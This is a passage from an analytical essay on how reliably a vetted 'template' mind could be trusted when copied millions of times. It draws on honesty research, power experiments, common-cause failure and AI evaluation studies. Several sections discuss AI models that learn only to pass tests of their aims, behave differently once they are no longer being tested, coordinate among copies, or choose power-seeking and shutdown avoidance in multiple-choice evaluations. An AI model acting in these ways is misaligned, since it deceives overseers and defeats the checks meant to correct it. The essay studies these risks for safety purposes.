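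The estimate for the top scorer is therefore an extrapolation from ordinary people, and it could easily be wrong. Many questionnaires have a ceiling, since an applicant cannot do better than give the most honest-sounding answer to every question. Suppose a test ranks people correctly up to the top 5%, but the order within that group is meaningless. The residual risk is then the average for the whole top 5%, which is about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 33,000 with r = 0.40, and 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 480 with r = 0.15.

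Whoever gets the highest of 1,000 noisy scores was probably also lucky, perhaps because the interviewer was in a good mood or the questions suited them. The formula accounts for ordinary luck, so it predicts that a candidate who scores 3.37 standard deviations above average on a weak test is only half a standard deviation better than average in propensity. It does not account for occasional large errors. If clerical mistakes give a random 1 in 10,000 candidates a top score, then roughly 1 in 11 of the highest scorers is an average person with a 1% risk. This alone raises the residual risk from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

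A developer may also choose a test that did well by luck. According to an appendix to the National Research Council report, a scoring rule looks better, perhaps much better, when researchers judge it on the same data they used to develop it. If a developer tries 20 worthless tests on 100 people each, the best of them will typically show a correlation of about 0.19 by chance alone. The formula would then give a residual risk of about 1 in 800, when the true risk is still 1 in 100. The developer can correct for this by checking the chosen test on new people.

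### Skilled deceivers

The formula applies to accidental errors. A candidate who knows what the assessor wants can also cause errors deliberately, and those errors will always favor the candidate.

The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warned that people can learn to mimic some of the responses of truthful test-takers. Its main concern was deceivers with strong incentives and enough resources to practice. The polygraph report it announced adds that the incentive to beat a test grows with the harm a successful deceiver could do. A position from which someone could influence millions of copies would be an unusually attractive target for deceivers.

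Dangerous people may avoid vetting by turning down jobs that require it. Officials told the committee that John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union, had instructions from his handlers to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph. The committee presented this anecdote as evidence that polygraphs deter spies.

Even a few skilled deceivers could dominate the top scores. Imagine a million candidates, including 100 deceivers who can always score in the highest group. Everyone else behaves as in the earlier model, with a base rate of 1% and r = 0.40. If the developer sets a pass mark and picks at random from those above it, the risk is roughly:

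| Candidates above the pass mark | Risk in the one chosen |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 in 370 |
| Top 15% | 1 in 700 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 11 |

At first, raising the pass mark removes ordinary offenders, and the risk falls. Beyond about the top 15%, it mostly removes honest people and leaves the deceivers, so the risk rises again. A developer who accepted only the top 0.1% would do much worse than one who picked at random, whose risk would be about 1 in 100.

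Nobody knows how many candidates would misuse the position and can reliably get a top score, and 100 in a million may be far too high an estimate. But even one in a million would put the risk among the top 0.1% at about 1 in 1,000. The risk can be as low as 1 in 33,000 only if such people make up no more than about 1 in 33 million of the candidates.

The risk would be lower if the test were hard to fake or if deceivers had no reason to enter the candidate pool. The Alignment Forum post on misalignment detectors gives an example. Someone wants to give £1 million to a French speaker and tests people by asking for the French for "I want a million pounds." If she asks strangers on the street, anyone who answers correctly probably speaks French. But once she advertises the prize and the question in advance, people will look up the answer, so a correct translation is almost no evidence that they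 speak it. An open competition to become a template would have the same problem, especially if the tests were published.

The post mainly argues that AI developers face a similar choice. If they train a model to pass a test of its aims, it may learn only how to pass. If they hold the test back until training is over and discard any model that fails, a pass is still informative. This works only if the model has not learned to recognize such tests in some other way.

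### Combining several tests

A developer could combine several tests, and an appendix to the National Research Council report describes two ways to do so. In parallel testing, a candidate has to pass every test. In serial testing, only people who fail one test go on to the next, and a single pass ends the process. Serial testing protects innocent people and saves money, but it gives a bad candidate several chances to get through, so parallel testing is clearly better for a template. Three independent tests that each catch 80% of spies catch only 51% when used serially. The committee thought that federal agencies were using the polygraph in roughly this way, since people who pass are not usually investigated further.

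If the tests are independent, their miss rates multiply. Two tests that each miss 20% of spies will together miss 4%, and three will miss 0.8%. The appendix warns that the gain shrinks when the tests depend on each other. To see how much, suppose that one spy in ten can beat every test, perhaps because he lies without any anxiety, and that the other spies' results are independent. Each test still misses 20% of spies overall. Starting from the committee's example of 1 spy in 1,000, the risk in someone who passes every test is:

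| Number of tests | Errors independent | Half of each test's misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 2 | 1 in 17,600 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 5,900 |

When the tests share errors, the third test slightly raises the proportion of spies among those who pass. It fails 16% of the remaining innocent people but only 9% of the remaining spies, because nearly all of those spies can beat any test of this kind.

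Graded scores behave similarly. Averaging four tests that each correlate at 0.15 with propensity gives a combined correlation of 0.30 if the tests are uncorrelated with one another. A candidate whose combined score is in the top 0.1% then has a residual risk of about 1 in 4,300. If the tests correlate with one another at 0.50, the combined correlation is only 0.19 and the risk is about 1 in 800. Adding more such tests cannot raise the combined correlation above 0.21 or lower the risk below about 1 in 1,100.

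Vetting methods probably share many of their errors. An integrity test, an interview and a security questionnaire all depend on what the candidate chooses to say, so a fluent liar may do well on all of them. Repeating one test mainly averages out random errors, such as those made by a tired examiner. A new source of information, such as bank records or former colleagues the candidate did not suggest, is more likely to catch someone the other tests missed.

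Research has not established how well any given combination of vetting methods works. The National Research Council found no study that directly measured what a polygraph adds to background checks, interviews or psychological tests. Security officials told the committee that the polygraph exposed more disqualifying behavior than any other method they used. The committee could not tell whether the machine itself was responsible, because many people confess when they believe that it works. Candidates who don't believe this lack that reason to confess.

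## Whether honest conduct carries over to new situations and to power

All the estimates of residual risk so far assume that copies will work in conditions like those in which researchers studied people. In some of those studies, for example, clerks took an integrity test and then worked in a shop. Copies may work unwatched and with far more power than a clerk, so premise 3, that the disposition holds in the conditions the copies will face, needs separate evidence. Psychologists have studied for about a century whether people who are honest in one situation are honest in others, and the correlations are lower than most people would guess.

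### Children who cheated in one task but not in another

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. They published the results between 1928 and 1930 as *Studies in the Nature of Character*. In a typical classroom test, the researchers collected the children's answers, secretly recorded them, and returned the papers with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. The researchers could then spot any answer that had changed. In other tests, children reported their own scores in athletic contests, or tried to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. The researchers also left coins within reach to see who would keep them.

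Time reported on May's early study of 245 children at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the children still cheated. Cheating increased when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

The more surprising result was that honesty on one kind of test only weakly predicted honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Children were much more consistent within one kind of test. Copying from an answer key correlated at about 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test months later. A teacher who caught a boy copying in the spring could expect him to copy again in the autumn, but could not infer much about whether he would keep a coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton reanalyzed their data in 1963 and found a modest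 general tendency to be honest.

### Mischel's challenge and the replies

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that the children were typical. He reviewed research on many traits and found that behavior in one situation rarely correlated above 0.30 with behavior in another, and that personality questionnaires did no better at predicting what people did. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behavior. Mischel thought that psychologists had greatly overestimated the influence of traits and underestimated that of situations. Few psychologists today accept the more extreme claims made on his side of the debate that followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

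Seymour Epstein made an influential reply in 1979. He argued that a single act is like a single exam question, which is a poor measure of what a student knows. When people recorded their feelings and behavior every day, one day predicted another badly, but averages over a couple of weeks often correlated at around 0.80. The standard formula for the correlation between two averages, each taken over n acts that correlate with one another at r, is:

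n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine kinds of honesty test and r = 0.23, this gives 2.07 ÷ 2.84, or 0.73. A child's average over nine tests would therefore predict the child's average over nine other tests fairly well.

This reply helps an employer, who mostly cares about how workers behave on average. It is less help to someone worried about one disastrous act. The correlation between an average over n acts and a single new act is:

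√n × r ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

A child's average score on the nine tests correlates at only 0.41 with what the child did on one new occasion. Even averaging infinitely many tests would raise that correlation to no more than √0.23, or 0.48.

Epstein also averaged mostly over days, and a person's days tend to be alike. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake tried averaging with 63 college students and 19 kinds of conscientious behavior, such as keeping tidy notes and turning up on time. Averaging over repeated occasions made each behavior a good predictor of itself, but different behaviors still correlated at only about 0.13. Averaging removes chance variation, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep, but it doesn't remove real differences between behaviors, as in someone who is reliably punctual and reliably untidy.

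William Fleeson suggested in 2001 that both sides were partly right. He had people report several times a day how they were acting. Each person's behavior varied a great deal, and a typical introvert was quite outgoing at times. Yet the average and spread of each person's behavior stayed much the same from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behavior. On this view, an honest person acts honestly most of the time but may still act dishonestly now and then.

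The dishonest acts that matter for choosing a template are the rare ones, which are hard to observe. If someone acts dishonestly on one occasion in 10,000, a study that checked on her 70 times over two weeks would have a better than 99% chance of recording no dishonesty.

Recent research has not raised the correlations much. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined studies of personality and behavior in economic games, in which people divide money or decide whether to cooperate. The correlations between traits and behavior ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, no higher than the ones Mischel criticized. Still, most of the traits that mattered had to do with how people act when they can exploit someone, which is encouraging because a position of trust offers the same opportunity.

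### The dispute about whether character exists

Since the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used this kind of research against a traditional picture of character. In that picture, an honest person is honest year after year and in many different kinds of situation. Doris calls such a trait global. A local trait, by contrast, covers only a narrow kind of situation, such as honesty when marking one's own exam. The argument runs roughly as follows:

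1. If most people had global virtues or vices, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving accordingly.
2. Experiments do not find this.
3. Most people therefore do not have global virtues or vices.

Harman and Doris argued that this is a serious problem for Aristotelian virtue ethics, which gives such traits a central place.

For premise 2, Harman and Doris relied mainly on experiments about helping and harming. In one, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not, though other researchers had trouble replicating this. In another, 70% of people who were alone tried to help a woman who seemed to have had an accident in the next room, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored her screams. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 65% of people obeyed instructions to give someone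 what they thought were electric shocks, up to a lethal level. They were struck by how small a change in the situation could make people behave well or badly, since a compassionate person's help should not depend on something like finding a dime.

Critics of premise 2 say that single acts are poor tests of character. Someone who stayed in her chair while a woman screamed may have cared about the woman but been afraid of embarrassing herself. Others suggest that people in Milgram's experiment had compassion but gave too much weight to a competing virtue, obedience. Behavior outside the laboratory also looks somewhat better. In 219 security camera recordings of aggression in public places, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time. But on average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them stepped in.

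Other philosophers reject premise 1. Rachana Kamtekar argues that a virtuous person is consistent by the standard of her own values and judgment, and may look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know her reasons. This is plausible, but it doesn't help an assessor much, because the assessor can learn her reasons only by asking her.

The most common reply accepts the conclusion but denies that it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Plato and Aristotle thought virtue was rare. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties, not because wrongdoing is disgraceful. Doris accepts that the experiments leave room for a few truly virtuous people.

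A developer needs only one person whose honesty carries over to new situations, so both views leave some hope, but they imply different ways to search. If nearly everyone's traits are tied to particular situations, it makes sense to test candidates in the exact conditions the copies will face and ignore how honest they are elsewhere. If a few people are honest everywhere, the developer has to tell them apart from the many who are honest only in the situations tested so far.

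Ordinary vetting would barely help identify people who are honest in every situation. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is, and that 95% of everyone else would also pass a background check. Passing then raises the chance that a candidate is honest in every situation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 950.

Harder tests would do better. Suppose a million candidates each face ten different temptations, and 35% of ordinary people resist any given one, the share who refused to continue to the maximum shock in Milgram's experiment. The 1,000 people who are honest everywhere pass all ten. If results on the temptations are independent, only about 28 of the others pass, so the developer could be fairly confident in anyone who did. But if the results correlate at 0.23, as the children's did, about 15,000 of the others pass, and only about 1 in 16 of those who pass is honest everywhere. So even a correlation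 too low to predict what a particular person will do can leave the rare honest people far outnumbered among those who pass.

### Experiments that gave people power

People with power often seem to behave worse than others. Power may cause this, or dishonest people may be especially keen to get power. To find out whether power is a cause, researchers have to assign it at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that did this with Swiss business students, using real money.

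In the simpler one, 162 students acted as leaders and each made one decision about pay. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the followers' pay, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' total pay by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, reducing the followers' pay by 180. Each leader had one or three followers, who sat in the same room but did not know who was paying them.

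| Estimated share of leaders who took extra at followers' expense | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The other experiment is more relevant to vetting, because the researchers measured the students' honesty several weeks beforehand with the HEXACO questionnaire. Just before the game, they also asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers shared this result with the whole group. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. The researchers randomly chose 72 of them to get two more followers in stage 2 and the very selfish fourth option in stage 3. The others kept one follower and three options throughout.

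| Estimated share of leaders | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained power: never selfish | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Gained power: selfish every time | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Same power: never selfish | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Same power: selfish every time | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Many of these students broke a rule they had just endorsed. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same followed that rule in stages 2 and 3, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

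Leaders with higher honesty scores were less selfish at the start (a standardized coefficient of −0.33). Bendahan and colleagues had also expected honest leaders to resist the effect of power, but they found no sign of this, and honest leaders became more selfish too. With only 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a high honesty score makes someone safe to trust with power.

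If power makes everyone more likely to misuse trust, a test can keep its validity coefficient while the chosen candidate becomes much more dangerous. The share of leaders who were never selfish fell from 40% to 22%, which corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation on a bell curve. In the earlier model, a candidate in the top 1 in 1,000 on a test with a correlation of 0.40 had a residual risk of 1 in 33,000 when the base rate was 1%. If power shifts everyone's propensity to misuse trust by half a standard deviation, the base rate rises to about 3.4% and the candidate's risk rises ninefold, to about 1 in 3,700, though the candidate is still much safer than average. Nobody knows whether serious misconduct would shift by the same amount as selfishness in a game.

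### A partial replication

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the one-decision experiment with 149 leaders at another European university. Leaders with more options were again more selfish, with 25% taking extra at their followers' expense when they had three options and 51% when they had four. The effect of having more followers did not replicate, as leaders with three followers were no more selfish than leaders with one (36% and 39%).

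The fourth option also paid far more, so its effect may be due to temptation as much as to power. About the same share of leaders took the milder selfish option whether or not the fourth was available (25% and 29%), and another 22% took the fourth when they could. Presumably, many of that 22% would have left their followers' pay alone if they could have gained at most 50 points, so someone who assessed them with only that smaller temptation would have thought them fair.

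Even this result depended on excluding 14 leaders whose groups were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When Giurge and colleagues included these leaders, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

### Whether some people become better with power

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured moral identity, or how important being moral is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and people with a weak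 one less aware.

Christopher Shea described the experiment in *Smithsonian* magazine in 2012. Students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a prize draw. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

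Several other studies suggest that power strengthens the tendencies people already have. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, found that power makes people more likely to follow their own preferences and ignore the people around them, whether those people are a good or bad influence. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which students listed either positive or negative thoughts about cheating on a partner, then remembered a time when they had been powerful or powerless. Among students who listed positive thoughts, those who remembered having power were more inclined to cheat.

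If this is right, a clean record could mislead an assessor. A bookkeeper may be honest because she goes along with the honest people in her office, and she may stop going along with them once she has power. A colleague with the same record who would have been honest even in a corrupt office might become even more reliable with power.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no protection. Moral identity and honesty-humility are different measures, and perhaps only moral identity helps. The methods also differ. Writing about power may not have the same effect as having it, and participants may guess what the researcher expects and behave accordingly, an objection that Bendahan et al. and Giurge et al. both make. Their experiments gave participants real control over other people's money, so they seem to be better evidence about the effects of power. In their review *Interpersonal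 Power* (2015), Sturm and Antonakis say that power seems both to change people and to free them to express themselves. The evidence that good character protects people from the effects of power is mixed so far, and a developer should not count on that protection.

Testosterone may also play a part. In the Swiss experiment, selfishness grew most among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone. PsyPost (2018) reports on a later study in which people with high testosterone gave more narcissistic answers after being made the boss, but the other 85% or so of the sample did not. The psychologist Nicole Mead concluded that power does the most harm when held by the people who want it most. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than decisions about money, but they are another reason to be wary of people who volunteer to be the template.

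### What laboratory power can show

Because the researchers assigned power at random, the experiments are good evidence that a change in someone's position can alter their behavior within about an hour, without changing who they are. The experiments also show how people act when nobody can punish them, which studies of ordinary jobs rarely show.

These experiments are poor evidence about how many people would misuse serious power. Taking extra points was within the rules, and students may have seen it as part of the game. Somebody who keeps an extra $10 in a laboratory might never steal from an employer. The leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average, and the experiment gave nobody a way to bribe, flatter or threaten them. Bendahan and colleagues also point out that their leaders faced no risk of getting caught, and that the game left out how people gain and lose power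 in real organizations.

Another problem is that the game split the losses among the followers. If a leader with one follower took 50 extra points, that follower lost 60. With three followers, each lost only 20. Leaders with more followers may have been more selfish partly because they did less harm to each person. The researchers defend this design by comparing it to a politician who steals a little from every taxpayer. The comparison is fair, but the experiment did not test what people do when more power lets them hurt each person more.

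### Predicting conduct outside the observed range

A vetting score may predict conduct in situations where researchers have not compared the two, but data from other situations cannot establish that it does. Suppose a test correlates at 0.40 with honesty at work, and honesty at work correlates at 0.23 with honesty in some new situation. If the test predicts honesty in the new situation only through what it reveals about honesty at work, its correlation with honesty there is 0.40 × 0.23, or about 0.09. But the two known correlations are compatible with anything from −0.80 to 0.98, and only observations in the new situation can narrow that range.

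Copies could work in situations that differ in several ways at once from those observed during vetting. They could have more power and less supervision. An emulation might also work long enough for value drift to matter, and a model might behave differently once it is no longer being tested. There is no record of how anyone behaves in that combination of circumstances.

A developer can widen the range of conditions it tests by increasing a candidate's power in steps and observing the candidate's conduct at each one. Many organizations promote people this way, and it would have identified the students who were fair with 50 points at stake and selfish with 150. It works less well on a candidate who plans ahead. For example, a clerk who intends to steal only once has good reason to handle small accounts honestly until someone trusts her with the largest.

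## How copying changes the cost of a selection error

Suppose a developer needs a million agents, and each candidate that passes vetting still has a 1% chance of being bad, meaning disposed to misuse trust. The developer could choose a million candidates independently or run a million copies of one. The expected number of bad agents is 10,000 either way. If the candidates are chosen independently, the actual number will almost certainly fall between 9,600 and 10,400. If one candidate is copied, there is a 99% chance that none of the agents are bad and a 1% chance that all million are.

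The expected harm would also be the same if each bad agent did the same amount of harm regardless of the others. But harm often depends on how many of the others are honest. If ten thousand of a million agents are thieves, the other 990,000 might report them, but if all million are thieves, there are no honest colleagues to do so. Copies of one mind might also find it easy to coordinate.

Copying is safer, though, when one bad agent can do all the damage. If every agent knows a secret and a single leak would be ruinous, a million independently chosen agents would almost certainly include someone willing to leak it, while a million copies of one agent have a 99% chance of including nobody. Copying is worse when honest agents can contain the bad ones, so whether the remaining error is tolerable when multiplied, as premise 4 requires, depends on which kind of harm the developer is worried about.

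### Why checks need independent errors

A company that requires two signatures on each payment relies on at least one of the two officers being honest. If each has an independent 1% chance of being a thief, the chance that both are is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the second officer is a copy of the first, the chance is 1 in 100, and the second signature gives no protection against theft. The second officer may still catch a mistake such as a mistyped amount, as long as the two copies don't always make the same mistakes.

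Partial dependence weakens the check as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to study what happens when two AI models check the same claims. When both checkers have the same chance p of being wrong, and their errors correlate at ρ, it simplifies to:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 1 in 900. That is about 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.1 weak.

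Voting has the same weakness when the voters are copies. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes mathematical results showing that a group tends to decide better than one person in suitable circumstances. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to 60% if the judges are copies that always reach the same verdict.

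Engineers have met this problem in machines. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in *Nuclear Safety*, such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and they contribute heavily to the risk from nuclear power plants. A plant might have three backup pumps, but one mistaken maintenance instruction could disable all three, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the plant look much safer than it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of these events that helps analysts estimate how often backups fail together.

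### Shared dispositions and rare lapses

If a template has a bad disposition that affects its ordinary work, such as a willingness to steal whenever nobody is looking, every copy has it too. A 1% chance that the developer picked a bad template stays 1% whether it runs ten copies or ten million, so adding copies increases the harm without making a bad pick more likely.

Another kind of defect is a lapse that happens only in unusual circumstances. For example, an otherwise honest assistant might approve a fraudulent payment if the request switches languages mid-sentence. Adding copies does make it more likely that at least one will lapse.

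Let q be the chance of a lapse on any one task. The chance of getting through one task without a lapse is 1 − q, and the chance of getting through N independent tasks is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one lapse is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million, the results are:

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one lapse | Expected lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
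| 500,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

A clerk who makes 50 decisions a day, 250 days a year, makes 500,000 decisions in a 40-year career. If she lapses on average once per million decisions, she will probably retire without a lapse, and her employer would rightly call her reliable. Copies with the same disposition that perform 10 million tasks a day would lapse about ten times a day.

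Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same formula for a program that runs repeatedly. Their example system processes ten inputs a second for ten hours, or 360,000 inputs. To keep the chance of failure over the ten hours down to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input has to be below about 3 in 10^15.

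The formula treats lapses as independent, but their triggers may not be. If a million copies read the same misleading news story one morning, they may all lapse together. An average of ten lapses a day could mean ten every day, or none for 999 days and 10,000 on the next. The second case is a common-cause failure, and a long clean record gives little warning of it.

Some defects are hard to classify. The payroll clerk's bad disposition stays hidden until she has sole control of the account. If her copies rarely had sole control, they would misbehave as rarely as copies with a harmless quirk. If the developer promoted all the copies to positions of sole control, they would all start stealing at once.

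### Testing the same mind many times

Copying also gives developers an advantage that employers lack. An employer can tempt an applicant only once or twice before the applicant catches on, and cannot undo the effects of the test. A developer can start every trial from the same saved state, so the copy remembers nothing of earlier trials. The developer can therefore repeat a temptation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time to find out what makes the copy misbehave. The results also apply to the specific mind the developer plans to use, whereas a validity coefficient describes a group of people.

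Repeated trials quickly expose a defect that shows up often. If a copy misbehaved in 1% of ordinary situations, the chance of its getting through even 1,000 varied trials would be about 1 in 23,000. Rarer defects are harder to exclude. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

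(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications among their patients.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the developer runs the copies 10 million times a day, up to 3,000 failures a day are still possible. Reducing that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of use.

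The true rate could be zero, so the upper limit is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious limit in later calculations can backfire, and that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations. For instance, if the developer starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 10,000 clean trials lead to an estimate of about 1,000 failures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, leads to about 500. A developer with other good evidence that the mind is reliable could reasonably expect far fewer.

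The limit could also be too low, because the rule covers only failures that somebody notices. When a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Secret misconduct is probably harder to notice than a surgical complication. If graders notice only half of a copy's failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

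Butler and Finelli thought testing could never establish the reliability that aircraft and nuclear controls need. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours would run on average for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 systems side by side would still take 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten. Copies of a mind may be much cheaper. Ten million copies would accumulate 10 billion hours in about six weeks, and 30 billion hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than required. Running the trials would then no longer be the main obstacle, but somebody would have to judge the work of 10 million copies, and the trials would have to resemble the work the copies will eventually do.

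### Why the trials must resemble use

The 3 ÷ n rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the copies will meet. If a copy treats large invoices differently from small ones, ten thousand clean trials with small invoices establish nothing about large ones. Evaluation awareness could make the whole sample unrepresentative, however many trials it contains.

Repeating the same situations also reveals less than testing different ones. Suppose a developer runs 100 situations 100 times each, for 10,000 trials, and the copy fails every time in 1% of all situations and never in the rest. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 situations triggers a failure. The developer would then record 10,000 successes after testing only 100 situations. For a failure of this kind, the upper limit is therefore 3%, not 0.03%, which would allow 300,000 failures a day. Testing 10,000 different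 situations would almost certainly have exposed the failure.

Testing a model once on each question can miss the opposite problem, an answer that is right only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in a test of ability. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. To get credit for a group, a model had to be right on four tries at each of its four questions, or 16 out of 16. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

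Small differences between models on single tries became large when the models had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 percentage points to 29.4. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have earned credit for about 70% of the groups, but it earned credit for 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who had tried only one of those three would have concluded that the model could do the task reliably.

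Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so these percentages are not typical of easy questions in general. The results also reflect mistakes such as miscounting mugs, not misconduct, so they don't estimate how often a model would misuse trust. But a test of honesty that asks each question once, in one wording, could miss the same kinds of inconsistency.

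In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from a limited number of trials by measuring the probability that a model would misbehave on each question, rather than recording only whether it did. Even if none of 1,000 questions produces misconduct, some are more likely to than others. They took the ten highest probabilities, rescaled them so that they fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against how rare they were, and extended the line to rarer cases.

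Jones and colleagues tested their method on older Claude models, mainly with requests for help in making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but if we knew only that 900 trials had passed without a failure, we could infer almost nothing about the worst of 90,000 questions. They did not study what happens when the questions in use differ in kind from the test questions, so their method does not solve the problem of unrepresentative trials.

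### Several templates instead of one

A developer could reduce the risk of a common-cause failure by dividing the million copies among several templates. If each template has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the risks are:

| Templates | All bad | Most bad | At least one bad | Copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,400 | 3.0% | 333,333 |
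| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 200,000 |

Using five templates instead of one almost eliminates the chance that every copy is bad, but makes it nearly five times as likely that some are. Suppose a million bad copies would do 100 units of harm. With one template, which has a 1% chance of being bad, the expected harm is 1 unit. With five, nearly all the risk is that exactly one is bad, which would mean 200,000 bad copies. If those copies do a fifth of the full harm, the expected harm is still about 1. If the honest copies limit the harm to 5, the expected harm falls to about 0.25. If the bad copies still do 90, it rises to more than 4.

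Using several templates is therefore a good choice when the copies check one another and someone can shut down a bad group in time, but a bad one when each group can do irreversible damage on its own. Requiring copies of two different templates to approve any dangerous action would keep the benefit of the extra templates without letting any one group do such damage alone.

The figures in the table assume that each template's chance of being bad is independent of the others', which is unlikely if all five passed the same vetting. Any kind of deceit that the vetting cannot detect could be in all of them. Suppose a tenth of each template's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all five would share. The chance that all five are bad is then about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 billion, and adding more templates would not reduce it.

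Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, studied a similar problem, how many backups an entity would need to avoid being wiped out. If each of N copies has an independent chance µ of destruction in a given period, the chance of losing them all is µ^N. In their simple model of correlated risk, a fraction r of M copies always survive or perish together, and the rest are independent. The chance of losing everything is then:

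µ^(1 + (1 − r) × M)

Copies that share a fate count as one copy. With µ = 1%, ten copies and r = 0.5, five copies share a fate, so the exponent is 6 instead of 10. If all the copies share a fate, r is 1 and the risk is µ, the same as for a single copy. Sandberg and Armstrong thought that risks common to all copies would probably dominate in reality, so that making more copies would stop helping beyond a certain point.

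The analysis concerns the loss of copies rather than misconduct by them. Someone who wants to survive needs only one good copy, so only the chance of losing all of them matters. A developer also has to consider the chance that at least one template is bad, and extra templates increase that chance.

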